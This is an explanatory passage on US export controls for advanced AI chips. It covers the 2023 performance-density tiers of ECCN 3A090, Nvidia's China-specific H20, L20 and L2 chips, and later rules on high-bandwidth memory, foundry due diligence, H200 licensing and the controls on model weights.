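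BIS said it wanted to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* reports that an official told reporters the aim was to prevent "chiplet workarounds". A chiplet is a small die that a manufacturer combines with others. Exporters apparently have to add up the scores of chiplets that share a package, because the technical notes refer to the "logic dies" of one integrated circuit in the plural. The density limit matters most when a company sells the small chips separately.

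Exporters divide TPP by the "applicable die area", which includes the full area of every logic die made with a non-planar transistor process. Manufacturers build part of each non-planar transistor upwards, often as a thin fin, which lets them fit more transistors into the same space than older, planar processes, whose transistors lie flat on the silicon.

This definition prevents some easy ways of lowering the density. A designer can't attach a large piece of cheap, older silicon to the processor and count its area. The area of high-bandwidth memory stacks doesn't count either, since they aren't logic dies.

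The performance density calculation counts the whole area of an advanced logic die, including the parts that store data or run the links. The wording also seems to include circuits the manufacturer has switched off. A company can therefore disable much of a large chip's arithmetic and report a low density without changing the die.

The technical notes do not explain how to calculate performance density for a chip made entirely with planar transistors. Performance density is total processing performance divided by applicable die area, and such a chip has no applicable die area.

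### The two tiers

BIS divided 3A090 into two paragraphs, each with two alternative tests. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets either test.

| Test | TPP | Performance density | Treatment of a data-centre chip going to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
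| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Exporter may notify BIS instead of applying for a licence |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Exporter may notify BIS instead of applying for a licence |

BIS put the most powerful data-centre chips in paragraph a. It described those in paragraph b as less powerful but still usable for training large AI systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". Officials briefing reporters called the paragraph b chips "gray-zone" chips.

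The tests overlap. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 meets both a.1 and b.2, because b.2 has no upper limit on TPP. If it is a data-centre chip, its exporter still can't use the notification procedure, which excludes any data-centre chip that meets a test in paragraph a.

A computer or circuit board that contains even one 3A090 chip generally falls under 4A090. A commenter objected that this rule was too broad for civilian products, but BIS kept it so that nobody could avoid the chip limits by putting the chip inside something else. BIS also found nine other entries on the control list, some for encryption products, that could include items just as powerful. It added a paragraph labelled "z" to each, with the same restrictions.

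### The A800, the H800 and a small dense chip

The A800 has a 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulate computations. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, so 3A090.a.1 covers it. The H800 performs about 494 trillion multiply-accumulate computations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The speed of the chips' links no longer affects whether they are controlled.

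BIS could have controlled the A800 and H800 without the density threshold by deleting the interconnect condition. Officials said the density threshold would capture both chips, according to Export Compliance Daily. *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) describes a notice that the government gave Nvidia six days after releasing the rule. The notice covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and Nvidia included the A800 and H800 among them.

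The two chips would probably also meet the density test. Nvidia would have needed a die larger than 843 square millimetres to bring the A800's density below 5.92, and one larger than about 2,670 square millimetres for the H800. Standard lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time.

Performance density can bring smaller chips under the controls. A hypothetical data-centre chip that performs 125 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 2,000. That is less than half the 2022 threshold, so 3A090 would not have covered the chip in 2022, whatever the speed of its links. With a die of 300 square millimetres, the chip has a density of 6.7, which would have put it under 3A090.a.2 in 2023, with the same presumption of denial as the H100.

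If the designer spreads the same circuits over 400 square millimetres, the density falls to 5 and the chip moves to 3A090.b.2. At 650 square millimetres, the density is about 3.1 and the chip is outside 3A090, with more than twice the original amount of silicon but the same computing power.

### What the limits leave out

Dividing a chip's TPP by each density threshold gives the die sizes at which its treatment changes. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of exactly 3.2 if its die measures 2,000 ÷ 3.2 = 625 square millimetres. On any larger die, it falls outside the entry. The same calculation for other data-centre chips gives these approximate limits, in square millimetres:

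| TPP | Under 3A090.a if the die is no larger than | Under 3A090.b if the die is larger than that, up to | Outside 3A090 if the die is larger than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Never | Never | Any size |
| 1,600 | 270 | 500 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 338 | 625 | 625 |
| Just under 2,400 | 405 | 750 | 750 |
| 2,400 | 405 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Just under 4,800 | 811 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 4,800 or more | Any size | Never | Never |

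A chip with total processing performance just under 2,400 avoids the controls only if its die is larger than about 750 square millimetres. That is very large, but a manufacturer can still print it in one piece. Nvidia later built its H20 chip within these limits.

At a TPP of 2,400, the die area needed to avoid a licence jumps from 750 to 1,500 square millimetres, because the performance density must be below 1.6 instead of 3.2. A designer would need at least two very large dies in one package. Getting almost to 4,800 without a licence would take about 3,000 square millimetres, or four of the largest possible dies, and the chip would have slightly less processing performance than a single A100. BIS allowed such chips without a licence, but few companies would have had a commercial reason to make them.

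The limits also exclude very small chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,590 is exempt at any performance density, and three of them have a combined TPP of 4,770. BIS presumably accepted this because each extra chip adds costs for packaging, circuit boards and links, and because a lower TPP threshold would have covered many more ordinary products.

The 2023 limits do not measure link speed or memory bandwidth, so a chip anywhere in the uncontrolled region can have as much of either as its designer can achieve. To sell in China under the 2022 limits, Nvidia had slowed its chips' links without reducing their processing performance. The 2023 limits instead gave designers a reason to reduce processing performance and keep the links fast. BIS still paid some attention to links, asking for comments on exempting chips with built-in hardware that stops buyers from combining them in large numbers.

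### Data-centre chips and gaming chips

The interconnect condition had also kept many gaming graphics cards out of 3A090. Once BIS removed the condition, it needed another way to distinguish gaming chips from data centre chips.

Whether 3A090 applies depends partly on a chip's purpose. Under Note 2, the entry does not cover a chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,000 is therefore exempt at any performance density, while a data-centre chip with the same figures might need a licence. Officials said they meant to spare chips for games, phones, electric vehicles and laptops.

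BIS included Note 2 partly because ordinary consumer chips become denser as manufacturers fit more transistors into each square millimetre. Without the note, the density limits would have covered more of these chips each year, even if BIS never changed the limits.

The test's weakness is that it depends on how a company designs and advertises a chip, while a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server. The ceiling of 4,800 limits how powerful each card can be, but not how many a buyer can collect. BIS had limited density because buyers could collect chips in this way. It recognised that the wording was imprecise and asked for comments on how to define chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres more precisely.

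Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in 3A090.a, but BIS let exporters send them to China under the same notification procedure as the less powerful data-centre chips. On 17 October Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new requirements covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, along with the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40 and L40S. A gaming chip comes under 3A090 only if its TPP is at least 4,800, so Nvidia must have calculated that the RTX 4090 reached this figure, unless it classed the card as a data-centre product.

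### License Exception NAC

BIS called the notification procedure License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). Exporters can use it for data-centre chips in 3A090.b, non-data-centre chips in 3A090.a, and computers that contain either. They can't use it for data-centre chips in 3A090.a.

An exporter who wants to send an eligible chip to China must notify BIS through its online licensing system at least 25 calendar days before shipping. The exporter also needs a written purchase order, except for commercial samples. BIS reviews the notification with the other export control agencies. On the 25th day after registration, BIS reports in its tracking system whether the exporter may use NAC and, if so, provides a confirmation number for the customs filing. The exporter does not need to submit a new notification for further shipments under the same purchase order.

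NAC is closer to a fast licence application than to an ordinary licence exception, because BIS can refuse. Exporters get an answer within a fixed time and avoid the presumption of denial that applies if they seek a licence for China. An official told reporters that BIS wanted a "streamlined and efficient approach" that took less time than licensing. But BIS did not list criteria for accepting or refusing a notification in the text of NAC, so a company designing a chip for 3A090.b could not be sure that BIS would let it sell the chip in China.

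Whatever the chip, exporters can't use the NAC license exception for military users or military purposes, and the exception doesn't override the separate restrictions on blacklisted companies.

BIS expected to receive 3,000 NAC notifications a year but only 200 additional licence applications under the new requirements, which suggests it thought exporters would rely mainly on notifications. In 2022 it had predicted 1,700 licence applications a year under the first set of controls, but it admitted in 2023 that the first year's total was lower.

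### More countries, and Chinese companies abroad

BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to all destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of US allies and partners. TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023) put the number at more than 40 countries and regions. Nvidia named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as examples, and noted that the requirement excluded Israel.

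Because BIS was mainly concerned that chips would reach China through these countries, it treated most of them far more leniently than China. For D:1 and D:4 countries, exporters could use NAC without notifying BIS, and licence applications for the more powerful data-centre chips generally had a presumption of approval. The licence requirement still gave BIS a record of who was buying the chips and a chance to stop a suspicious sale.

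BIS also wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries or running their own data centres abroad, and cited public reports of both. It now required a licence to send 3A090 chips anywhere to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. For example, a Chinese cloud company could not avoid the limits by building a data centre in Germany.

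But a Chinese developer could still rent controlled chips from a cloud company based elsewhere. One commenter raised this gap after the 2022 rule. BIS said it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond through regulation. It asked cloud companies how they might identify customers developing powerful AI models.

The wider country list could also have disrupted the supply chain, because companies assemble and test chips in some of the newly covered countries. Nvidia warned that it might have to move some operations. BIS gave companies doing this work a temporary general licence until the end of 2025, provided they were not based in Macau or a D:5 country and the finished products were for use outside the restricted destinations.

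The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips used the new country list, which created a problem for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry in Taiwan might not know the TPP of a chip it was making for a Chinese customer. BIS gave foundries a warning sign that was easier to check: a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process. If a product for a company based in Macau or a D:5 country has both features, the foundry has to find out more before shipping.

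### An earlier date for Nvidia

The rule gave companies until 17 November to prepare. Fortune (2023) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the rule took effect.

On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirements applied immediately to its data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. In its filing the next day, Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, but not the L40 or the RTX 4090, which it had named as covered a week earlier. The notice gave Nvidia 25 fewer days to prepare for the chips that BIS considered most dangerous. According to TechNode, customers such as Tencent and ByteDance could no longer get any AI products from Nvidia.

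BIS had kept the delay to about 30 days to limit stockpiling, but Nvidia said the US made the curbs on its chips take effect even sooner. The company was less troubled than its customers. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, wrote that worldwide demand was strong enough to prevent any meaningful near-term effect on its results (quoted in Fox Business, *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*).

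### The corrections of April 2024

At the October briefing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the administration planned to update the controls "at least annually". The first changes came within six months, in another BIS interim final rule that took effect on 4 April 2024. It revised and clarified both this rule and the chipmaking equipment rule released the same day as this one. Comments were due by 29 April, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024).

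The main change for chip exporters was to NAC. In the October version, NAC covered both shipments that required notifying BIS, such as those to China, and shipments that did not, such as those to Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. In April, BIS limited NAC to shipments that required notification, which were those to Macau, D:5 countries and companies headquartered there, wherever those companies operated. Exporters to the other restricted countries could use a new exception, License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), without notifying BIS. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises export controls on semiconductor manufacturing and advanced computing items* notes that both exceptions are in the same section of the EAR.

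BIS also amended the control list entries for advanced chips, the licence requirements for related encryption products, and the restrictions on what Americans may do to support chipmaking in China. The document was 166 pages long, but Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations Episode V* called most of the changes marginal compared with those of October 2022 and October 2023. The corrections took effect on the day BIS published them, and exporters who had spent the winter adapting to the new limits still had to check their procedures again.

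## Which chips were built to fit the 2023 limits, and how did BIS respond?

Nvidia designed chips to fit the 2023 limits before they took effect. On 9 November 2023, 23 days after BIS released the rule, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia had samples of three new data-centre chips for China, the H20, the L20 and the L2, with mass production due to start within a month. Patel and his co-authors, who write for the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, admitted that they had expected the new rule to close every loophole.

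### How closely the chips fit

The H20 uses the same die as the H100, but Nvidia cut its 16-bit speed by about 85 per cent. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists that speed as 148 trillion operations per second, so the chip's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9. Wccftech reported the same density, compared with 19.4 for the H100.

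A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is outside 3A090 if its density is below 3.2. The H20 met both conditions, so it needed no licence under the entry. If it had performed two trillion more operations per second, for a total of 150 trillion, its TPP would have reached 2,400, where the density limit drops to 1.6. The H20's density is well over that limit, so it would have needed a licence.

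Nvidia based the other two chips on its graphics cards. According to Guru3D, the L20 uses the AD102 die, which is also in the RTX 4090, and the L2 probably uses the smaller AD104. The table's scores for all three chips are calculated from their published 8-bit speeds, which give the same TPP as the 16-bit speeds.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Nearest limit |
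|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | about 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | about 609 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | about 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 is 1.3 per cent below its nearest limit, the L20 about 2 per cent and the L2 3.5 per cent. The density limit constrained the L20's design. Guru3D linked the design to the TPP threshold of 4,800, but the chip's TPP is less than half that.

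If each chip had slightly exceeded these limits, it would have fallen under 3A090.b and not faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia could then have notified BIS and waited 25 days for an answer. But BIS could have refused, and Nvidia avoided that risk by reducing performance a little more.

### Fast memory and fast links

Nvidia cut far less from the specifications that BIS had stopped measuring or had never measured. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with the H100's 80, and reads it at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350. Its NVLink connections run at 900 gigabytes per second, the same speed as the H100's and more than twice the A800's.

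Patel and colleagues estimated that one of the new chips would run large language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100, despite having only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. Most of the estimated advantage comes from the chip's memory.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read them in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21. Each token also requires about two arithmetic operations per weight, which take the H20 less than half a millisecond. The H20's arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time in this example, and Nvidia could slow them down a great deal without delaying the answer. The H20 finishes each token about a sixth sooner than the H100 because its memory is faster.

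The H20's advantage shrinks as the number of users grows. A chip can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for each of several users, so adding users increases the arithmetic but not the reading of weights. In this example the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. In practice the chip also has to read stored data about each user's conversation. This reading increases with the number of users, which helps the H20, particularly when conversations are long.

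The H20 is much worse than the H100 at tasks limited by arithmetic speed, such as processing a user's question or training on existing text. In these tasks, a chip can process many tokens in parallel each time it reads the model's weights. A developer might need six or seven H20s to match one H100 for this work.

Reinforcement learning falls between training a model and using it to answer users. The developer has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, and each attempt at a difficult problem can run to thousands of tokens. A company could generate them on H20s and use faster chips to adjust the weights. As developers came to rely more on this method, a limit based only on arithmetic speed restricted less of the work needed to build a strong model.

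Fast links matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip, so the chips sharing a model have to exchange results for every token. DeepSeek-V3, the model trained on H800s, has 671 billion weights, which at 8 bits each fit in the combined memory of eight H20s (768 gigabytes) but not of eight H100s (640 gigabytes). An H20 can do about 160 operations in the time its links take to move one byte, compared with nearly 2,500 for the H800, so its links are much less likely to slow it down.

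### Raimondo's warning

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo responded to such redesigns in a speech on 2 December 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that she singled out Nvidia and told chip executives in the audience that national security mattered more than short-term revenue. She warned that if they redesigned a chip around "a particular cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

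Raimondo was warning companies that BIS might restrict a chip below the limits once it noticed the chip. This undercut the idea of a numerical limit. A company that designs a chip to stay outside 3A090 has followed the law, and the entry's numbers are useful to exporters only if they can rely on them.

BIS left the H20 uncontrolled through the end of 2024. Two of its later interim rules, from December 2024 and January 2025, dealt with memory sold on its own and with companies that misreport what their chips can do. Neither stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China.

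### The control on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a third paragraph, 3A090.c, to the entry to control high-bandwidth memory. The bureau explained that advanced AI models and supercomputers need this memory's capacity and bandwidth. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with the memory control.

The paragraph uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

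Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

BIS controls memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A high-bandwidth memory stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3. An ordinary graphics memory chip might move 64 gigabytes per second through a package of 168 square millimetres, for a density of about 0.4. The threshold covered all the high-bandwidth memory then in production, but not the cheaper memory in graphics cards and laptops.

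As with performance density, dividing by area stops a manufacturer from avoiding the limit by selling smaller stacks.

The control also covers foreign-made memory, which mattered because two of the three main manufacturers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. BIS applied it through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. BIS also created License Exception HBM, which allows some shipments to American and certain allied companies operating in restricted countries if the density is below 3.3.

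Paragraph c does not apply to memory that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor, if the combined product's main function is processing. BIS judges that product by its TPP and performance density instead. Samsung could no longer sell stacks of high-bandwidth memory to a Chinese chip designer without a licence, but Nvidia did not need one to sell that designer's customers the H20, which includes 96 gigabytes of such memory.

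The control targeted Chinese AI chips. BIS can't stop one Chinese company from selling a chip to another, however high the chip's TPP, but it can make the parts for it harder to get. Chinese AI chips were already competitive in 2023, when Patel and colleagues placed Huawei's Ascend 910B between the A100 and the H100 in performance and reported that several large Chinese cloud companies were buying it.

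### Transistor counts for foundries

A foundry outside China could make a chip for a Chinese designer if the chip was below the 3A090 limits, but the foundry usually had to rely on what the designer said about its performance. In 2023 BIS had given foundries a warning sign, which was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained why this had not worked. A chip could meet the 3A090 thresholds with fewer than 50 billion transistors, and the warning sign did not cover such chips. A customer could also order a die with just under that number and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts barred foundries from analysing a customer's design files, and even a foundry that could read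 them might struggle to work out the chip's performance. BIS also called the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "not hypothetical".

BIS therefore reversed the starting assumption. From 31 January 2025, a foundry or packaging company must presume that an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. According to Covington (2025), the term covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or smaller process, or with non-planar transistors. That includes the main processor of most modern phones. While the presumption holds, the company needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world.

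PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests that the chip is outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests to its transistor count.
- A packaging company on a BIS list of approved companies makes the attestation.

The second and third routes limit the finished product to 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, BIS scheduled the limit to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, because ordinary chips gain transistors as manufacturing improves.

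BIS chose these measures because the manufacturers can check them. A foundry knows which process it is using and can estimate the transistor count. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a die of about 305 square millimetres would hold 30 billion transistors.

Transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. A chip with the H100's performance density would reach a TPP of 1,600 with about 82 square millimetres and 8 billion transistors, and that density would put it under 3A090.a. An attestation that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors would remove the presumption but not the licence requirement, because the ordinary limits still apply. The foundry would again have to rely on the designer's honesty for small, dense chips, although a buyer would need many of them to match one H100.

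None of this affected the H20, because Nvidia had published the chip's performance. BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption in November 2026.

### The letter on the H20

BIS finally restricted the H20 by letter. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the chip to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the D:5 countries. According to Nvidia's statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the requirement also covered any other circuit achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof".

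BIS's criteria were the two features that the 2023 test did not measure. It did not use TPP or performance density, which makes sense because any limit on those low enough to cover the H20 would also have covered much weaker products. Its stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS had created the power to send letters on that ground in the October 2022 rule.

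The criteria set no numerical limits other than the H20's own specifications. A designer could read them as limits of about 4,000 gigabytes per second for memory and 900 for links, but "combination thereof" is hard to apply. It might mean a chip with slightly slower memory and slightly faster links was covered, but Nvidia's statement gave no formula for combining the two. The L20 and L2 were probably not covered, since they have slower graphics memory and no NVLink.

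AMD faced a similar restriction on its MI308, another chip for China. Both companies had followed the published limits, and in April 2025 the text of 3A090 still appeared to allow H20 exports to China without a licence.

Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April, along with a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

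### Licences for a share of the revenue

The restriction stayed strict for just over three months. In July the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a truce in its trade war with China (Fortune, 2025). The licence requirement stayed in place, but officials began to grant licences. Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, that the government had started reviewing applications in late July and that some Chinese customers had received licences, but that the company had shipped nothing under them.

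According to a company filing quoted by Capital Brief, US officials had "expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but the government had published no regulation to that effect. AMD was to pay the same share. Nvidia warned investors that a request for a percentage of its revenue could lead to litigation.

That warning had some basis, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The administration could argue that the companies had agreed to pay voluntarily, but that is harder to argue when the licence came with an expectation of payment.

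The arrangement did not address what the H20 could do. The chip's memory and links were as fast in August as in April, when the government treated them as a supercomputer risk. One defense of the change is that China would otherwise buy Huawei's chips and strengthen a competitor, though the government could have made the same argument in April.

Nvidia estimated in August that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems were resolved (Fortune, 2025), but it sold only about $50 million worth. VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call attributes the shortfall to geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

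### The ceilings of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced a much larger concession. Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, and AMD the MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra). The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its TPP is about 15,800, almost seven times the H20's.

BIS put the policy into the EAR on 15 January 2026. It used a final rule, with no request for comments, and relied on the same ECRA exemption as for its interim rules. The limits in 3A090 did not change. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead changed how it reviews applications, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for chips going to China or Macau that are below both of these ceilings:

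- A TPP of 21,000.
- A "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

DRAM is the standard type of working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is one form of it. Exporters add up the bandwidth between the chip and all its DRAM, whether or not the memory is in the same package. If the chip reaches some of its memory over a link to other chips, that bandwidth must count as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer can't exclude it from both counts by moving the memory.

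BIS set these ceilings to fit two existing chips, the MI325X and the H200, whereas companies had designed chips to fit its earlier limits. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, within half a per cent of the TPP ceiling, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both ceilings, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

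AI chips now had a published threshold for memory bandwidth, more than two years after the H20 appeared. Interconnect bandwidth returned to the rules without a limit, but applicants must report it and a laboratory must confirm it.

The applicant must also meet conditions that have little to do with the chip's performance. It has to certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert foundry capacity from them. The buyer has to screen its customers and prevent military users from reaching the chips remotely. An independent laboratory based in the United States has to test a sample from every shipment, and the testing has to take place in the country.

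Another condition makes it hard to sell another China-only chip like the H20. For each product, the total processing performance a company ships to China and Macau can be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its limit would be zero. BIS's summary also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, but the amended regulations don't include that cutoff.

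The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. A shipment straight from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200, still faces a presumption of denial (Covington, 2026). The chips therefore have to enter the United States before going to China, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff on entry. This may be how the administration avoided the constitutional problem with the H20 arrangement, because a tariff taxes imports, not exports.

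The presumption of denial also remains for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so a Chinese cloud company has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Frankfurt. This looks backwards, because BIS had spent years trying to keep such chips out of China itself. However, the volume cap and the testing give BIS more control over shipments to China than it would have over sales from third countries.

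Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified the rule in a BIS press release by saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

### Where sales to China stand

By mid-2026 the main obstacle to H200 sales in China was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and restricted imports of the chip. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, despite the American approvals (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

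ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. The shipments also needed American licences, and both governments decided case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

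Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers in all.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

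According to an earlier Reuters report cited in the same article, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales had covered all of them, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. The January rule still allows licences for more, but Nvidia has no current plans to ship them.

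## How did the January 2025 rule extend the limits to model weights and to whole countries?

The limits in 3A090 apply to each chip separately, but developers train leading AI models on many chips at once. At the average speed of DeepSeek's H800s in training, one chip would need more than 7,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 30,000 chips would need about three months. Training depends on the total computing power a buyer can assemble, which the 2022 and 2023 limits did not measure.

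In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the total computing power that most countries and many companies could buy. It also required a licence to export the weights of certain models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, so the evidence on its merits comes from its text and from what AI developers did afterwards.

### Why BIS looked beyond the single chip

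The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that its earlier controls covered countries where even a few advanced chips could help their armed forces. The new rule covered large numbers of chips going anywhere else. Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries already needed a licence, but an exporter who didn't recognise the buyer's Chinese parent would not apply for one, and BIS would not find out about the sale. If every large export needed a licence or a documented exception, BIS could see where the chips went.

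Weights were a separate problem because a company could train a model in a permitted country, and a thief could then copy the weights to China without moving any chips. Whoever has the weights can skip months of training on thousands of chips and can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. One theft could be enough because nobody can recall the copies.

BIS also wanted the largest clusters and newest model weights to stay in the United States and allied countries at first, so that officials could study the risks of each generation of models before it spread.

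The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president, and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of it and 365 days for three paragraphs on data-centre security, according to *Advanced Compute Resources*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) web page for exporters. The 120-day period and the comment period both ended on 15 May. Goods in transit that day could still arrive under the old rules until 16 June. Companies had only about 30 days to comply in 2023, but BIS argued that this rule needed a longer delay because it set new worldwide requirements for a fast-growing industry. The Federal Register (2025) recorded 67 comments.

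### What the weights control covers

BIS added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the "parameters" of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters are all the values a model learns in training, mostly its weights.

BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's capability. It set the limit at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored weaker models worldwide and foreign developers offered them too, so a lower limit would have achieved little. Government experts expected models above the limit to make it much easier to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

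The entry's technical notes explain how to count. For each piece of training data, a model first calculates an output, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes twice as much arithmetic. For a simple network, that makes six operations per weight for each piece of data:

Training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of data

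For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the limit. Training it on another two trillion tokens would exceed the limit.

Developers must also count any later training, such as fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose). They don't count data collection and cleaning.

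A developer could try to stay below the limit by having one large model write the training text for another, and BIS dealt with this in a separate note. Suppose a company trains model A with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, has it write text, and trains model B with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, partly on that text. Neither model reaches the limit by itself. But if more than 10 per cent of B's training uses unpublished text from A, and A's weights are unpublished, the company must add A's training to B's. The total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so B needs a licence. If A's weights are public, the company adds only the operations A used to write the text.

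This works when one company owns both models. A company that buys training text generated by someone else's closed model usually cannot know how many operations went into that model, and the note does not say what the company should do.

### Published and fine-tuned models

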